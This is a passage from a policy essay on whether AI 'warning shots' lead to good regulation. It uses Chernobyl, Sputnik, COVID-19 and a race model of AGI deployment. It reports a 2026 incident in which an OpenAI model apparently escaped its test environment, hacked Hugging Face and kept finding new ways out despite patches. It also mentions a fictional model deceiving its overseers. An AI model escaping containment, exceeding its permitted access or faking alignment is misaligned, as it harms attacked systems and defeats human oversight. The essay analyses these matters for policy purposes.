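The event that gets noticed may not be the most informative one. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that little about the Hugging Face break-in was new, and asks why it drew attention. Earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had not made the news at the time. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calls for automated tools to flag viral but minor incidents, because media attention distorts what policymakers see.

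The idea that people then update on the danger they have seen is too simple. The day after OpenAI admitted its part, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether the attack would finally lead to safety rules. But commentators drew lessons that point to quite different rules:

- *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* treats it as a systems problem more than an alignment problem, which suggests better engineering around the models.
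- Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers never intended, which suggests changing how companies train models.
- *When guardrails go wrong* stresses that other companies' closed models failed to help the defenders because of their safety limits, while an open model did help. That suggests looser limits and more open models.
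- Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, denied that the real lesson was an AI gone rogue and warned that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

These writers agreed on most of the facts, but each found support for a view people held before July. This weakens the argument, because people don't all draw the same lesson from an event. It also makes the outcome harder to predict, since policy will follow whichever interpretation the people in charge hear first.

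### Chernobyl, Sputnik and COVID-19

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. Soviet designers had known since at least 1983 that lowering the control rods, which should shut down a reactor of that type, could briefly raise its power instead, but nobody had properly warned the operators. The government said nothing in public for almost three days, until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout.

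Much of the outside world took Chernobyl as evidence against nuclear power in general. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, although none of them shared the Soviet design. Italy relied on imports and on fossil fuels, which kill far more people per unit of electricity. Soviet secrecy had kept a known fault from the operators, but this got much less attention. At first even specialists accepted a Soviet account that mostly blamed the operators, and an international safety group corrected it only in 1992.

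Some people did learn the other lesson. Within five months, governments had agreed a treaty that obliges countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and Soviet engineers modified the remaining reactors. But the treaty covers accidents, so it would not have required anyone to report a fault like the one known in 1983. In a close parallel, OpenAI staff repaired an outage in early July without knowing what another team had seen in May. If people blame AI in general for the next such accident, the failure to pass on a warning may again go unexamined.

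Sputnik shows how a shock can make a danger worse. The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite on 4 October 1957, and Americans concluded that they were falling behind. Congress created a space agency and spent heavily on science and education. This response worked for people who mainly feared losing the lead.

But the larger danger was nuclear war, and there the shock of Sputnik fed an arms race. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles ready. The United States still had more than 1,000 by 1967, though it would have built many of them without Sputnik. When DeepSeek released its cheap model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", meaning that America should hurry.

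COVID-19 killed millions of people, and it was clear that an infectious disease was the cause. Yet Congress dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a large spending bill that the Biden administration had proposed. The members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, without the United States. By the autumn of 2021, more than half of American states had passed laws that weakened officials' powers to act in an epidemic, because many voters had come to fear lockdowns more than another epidemic.

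COVID-19 is therefore a different kind of failure. A shock that points to the right risk can still leave a country less able to deal with it if people are later angrier about the response than about the disaster.

### Likely wrong lessons from AI events

A deepfake scandal leads naturally to rules about labelling, like those some American states already have for campaign advertising. But forgers can ignore such rules. Whoever made the fake Slovak recording wanted listeners to believe it, and so had no reason to label it. Labels can even help forgers. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made readers more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. Labelling recordings also does nothing about chatbots, which can persuade people without any recording.

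After a cyberattack, the obvious remedy is to use more AI for defence. That is a good remedy for hacking, but it also brings AI companies more business and gives AI agents wide access to the systems they protect. If the larger danger is an agent that acts without permission, this defence puts such an agent where it can do the most harm. The lesson about open models has a similar drawback, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Someone who worries more about a few companies controlling AI would still want open models.

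If the first shock comes from a rogue agent, it will suggest isolating tests better. This would probably have prevented July's attack, and any plausible safety plan includes it. But *We have been warned* argues that if poor isolation was the cause, OpenAI could likely patch over the problem until it ran into deeper difficulties, and that the warning would meanwhile lose its force. Isolation may also fail. *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* reports that OpenAI repeatedly patched its test environment and that a model kept finding other ways out.

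Retraining has the same weakness. *Asking Nicely* points out that a model that seems better aligned after an incident may not actually be. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* fools its overseers in this way.

Labels, AI defences and isolation are all valid responses to part of what happened. They do harm only when they use up the willingness to act, which is the main problem with labels, or when they strengthen whatever causes the larger danger, which is the main problem with AI defences.

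### A race that a disaster does not slow

The economist David Tan gives a more general reason to expect little from a shock. His model first appeared in December 2025, and he revised it as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). Two countries race to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays the cost of building it, *I*. With probability *p* the system is safe and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country *D*, whichever of them caused it. The expected payoffs are:

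- Leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country subtracts one from the other to decide whether to lead or follow. The difference is (1 − 2*S*)*pV* − *I*, so leading is better whenever the prize is worth more than *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)*p*), regardless of the size of the disaster.

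In an invented example, the system is 80% likely to be safe, costs 10 to build and brings a prize of 30, all of which goes to the leader. A warning shot then convinces both countries that a catastrophe would cost three times what they had thought.

| | Catastrophe costs each country 100 | Catastrophe costs each country 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's expected payoff | −6 | −46 |
| Follower's expected payoff | −20 | −60 |
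| Advantage of leading | 14 | 14 |
| Prize above which leading beats following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Prize above which leading is worth doing at all | 37.5 | 87.5 |

In the range between the last two rows, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both countries would lose by deploying, but each still prefers to deploy first. The shock widens this range from 25 to 75, so countries race towards an expected loss in more situations.

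The problem gets worse if each country thinks it is more careful than its rival. If a country rates its own system 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%, then by its own estimate, leading also reduces the chance of catastrophe. That reduction is worth more the worse the catastrophe would be. With *D* at 100, leading beats following for any prize above zero, so in this version a warning shot speeds up the race.

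The result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything, which Tan justifies by arguing that AGI would give its first owner military, economic and political dominance. If the follower gets half the prize, leading has no advantage and no prize is large enough to justify a rush. In the example, giving the follower 20% raises the threshold for leading from 12.5 to about 21. A 40% share is needed to raise it to the level that would be best for both countries together, which is higher than either would choose alone because it counts the harm to both.

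It is unclear whether the winner would take everything. Several companies now sell comparable models, and followers catch up within months. But Tan's claim is about a later system that improves itself too quickly for anyone to catch up, and evidence about today's market can't settle that claim.

Tan's model is also gloomier than it needs to be because it assumes that a warning shot changes beliefs about *D*. A rogue agent would mostly give people evidence about *p*, the chance that a system is safe, and changes in *p* do not cancel out. If the break-in halved both countries' estimates of *p* from 80% to 40%, the threshold would double to 25. A very large prize would outweigh this effect. If the prize were worth a hundred times the cost of building, leading would still look better than following whenever *p* was above 1%.

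The model also assumes that if one country holds back, the other goes ahead. If both held back, each would get zero in the example, which is better than −6. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, modelled the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that his model describes a race already under way. The two models differ here less in their mathematics than in whether either side could believe a promise to stop. A shock that frightened both governments at once might make such a promise easier to believe, if each could check that the other was keeping it.

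Tan does accept that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs. He proposes either a treaty that shares the winnings or a deposit that a developer loses if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. To remove the suicide region, the deposit would have to equal twice the cost of the catastrophe to each country. He concedes that nobody could post that much against global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still slow the race somewhat. The weeks-long pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that developers sometimes hold back without either measure, though briefly.

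### The case against hoping for a disaster

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares treated COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. Governments had still not banned *gain-of-function* research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Soares thought that banning it should have been far easier than restraining AI, because only a few researchers wanted it and governments often paid for it, whereas enormous commercial interests stand behind AI. He concluded that anyone who expects a sensible reaction to an AI shock must explain why the voices of reason would be much more effective next time.

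He took one reply fairly seriously, which was that the people giving governments good advice were too young and new to be heard, but would be senior by the next shock. Events since then have weakened his case a little, though the response was partial and took years. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, funders have broadly stopped paying for gain-of-function research since the pandemic, but it remains legal and few people can see what private laboratories do.

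The test may also be a poor one. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* reports from memory, without much certainty, that leading biosecurity specialists saw easier ways to make progress than a ban. If few of them pushed for one, its absence is weak evidence of what governments do when experts agree. Governments have also handled some dangers well, such as the year 2000 computer bug and unsecured Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991, though those remedies threatened no large industry.

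*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay by the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, gives another argument against this hope. It describes a hypothetical AI that kills thousands of intensive care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have moved on, and some are arguing about end-of-life care instead. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, by contrast, four such deaths are enough to produce a new law within weeks. Both scenarios are invented, but the essay's is closer to what happened in the ethylene dibromide, Romanian and Minab cases, where each institution described the part it knew.

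According to the essay, a shock persuades only people who have decided beforehand that such an event would show AI to be dangerous, who recognise it quickly when it comes, and who know what to do next. This explains why specialists reacted more strongly than the public to the Hugging Face break-in. The conclusion is also convenient for a campaigner, whose work is to prepare people in this way.

### Policies ready before the shock

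The main reply to the sceptics is that people can prepare a policy response as well as preparing the public. The USA Patriot Act may have been opportunism, but it shows that having a proposal ready can determine what an event leads to. Anyone who prepares can benefit from this, including the AI companies.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI call for emergency plans that limit the immediate harm and make sure that governments afterwards install "robust solutions rather than shallow, local patches". A first shock that points to the wrong risk would defeat the second aim. If a rogue agent led only to better isolation, that would be a local patch in their sense.

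Barnett and Scher's central proposal is an "off switch", meaning the legal powers, institutions and technical means to halt dangerous AI work around the world. Governments would need to know, for example, where the large stocks of AI chips are and who can order a data centre to stop. Halts could be short or long, and the rules could differ by activity, so that officials could respond to a terrorist's misuse without stopping everything. Barnett and Scher argue that people who doubt the danger of misaligned AI should want this too, since it would also help against terrorism and conflict between states. But they want an eventual halt, so sceptics will suspect that a first use would lead to more. They also admit that false alarms would do harm and that someone might seize the switch for illegitimate ends.

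Less drastic measures can address several dangers at once. A rule that companies must report near-misses would cover agents that get out of a test, users who ask for help with a pathogen, and chatbots that miss signs that a user is suicidal. Outside auditors with access to a company's records could examine all three. If the first shock is a cyberattack, a reporting law passed in response would still help with the next danger, as long as legislators didn't limit it to cyberattacks. This is a strong answer to the third step of the argument.

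Reports don't stop anything by themselves, though, as OpenAI's unheeded warning in May showed. How officials sort the reports matters too. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests that governments investigate types of incident that are spreading quickly or have become common, and only monitor types that are rare or have never happened. That would be sensible for most harms, but for an engineered pandemic or an AI that escapes control, it would repeat the mismatch in the reporting system, because the most dangerous events would get the least attention.

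### The opposite complaint

All of this assumes that catastrophe is the larger danger and everyday harms are the distraction, but some critics think the reverse. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the industry's demand for energy and water, its use of other people's work, its surveillance and its concentration of power. They add that licences and expensive safety rules may protect the largest companies from smaller rivals.

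They apply this to July's attack as well, arguing that calling the agents "rogue" made OpenAI's security failures look like quirks of a machine, when ordinary law on corporate responsibility, cybersecurity and product safety should have applied. They are right about responsibility, but California has since sued OpenAI, so the label did not protect the company for long. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* gives a more accurate account, in which developers are responsible for what their models do but do not fully control them.

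The evidence for a distraction effect is weak. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with news headlines found none, and in the autumn of 2026, legislators still passed laws on chatbots and children while newspapers debated extinction. Officials may have less attention to spare than the public, but no one seems to have tested that.

Lawmakers can miss both kinds of danger even when no shock has misled them. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by American state committees, found that the reports mostly described harms to individuals and overlooked wider ones. They treated algorithmic bias, for instance, as only a matter of requiring risk assessments. Industry had a disproportionate voice, and the committees hardly considered slowing or refusing the use of AI.
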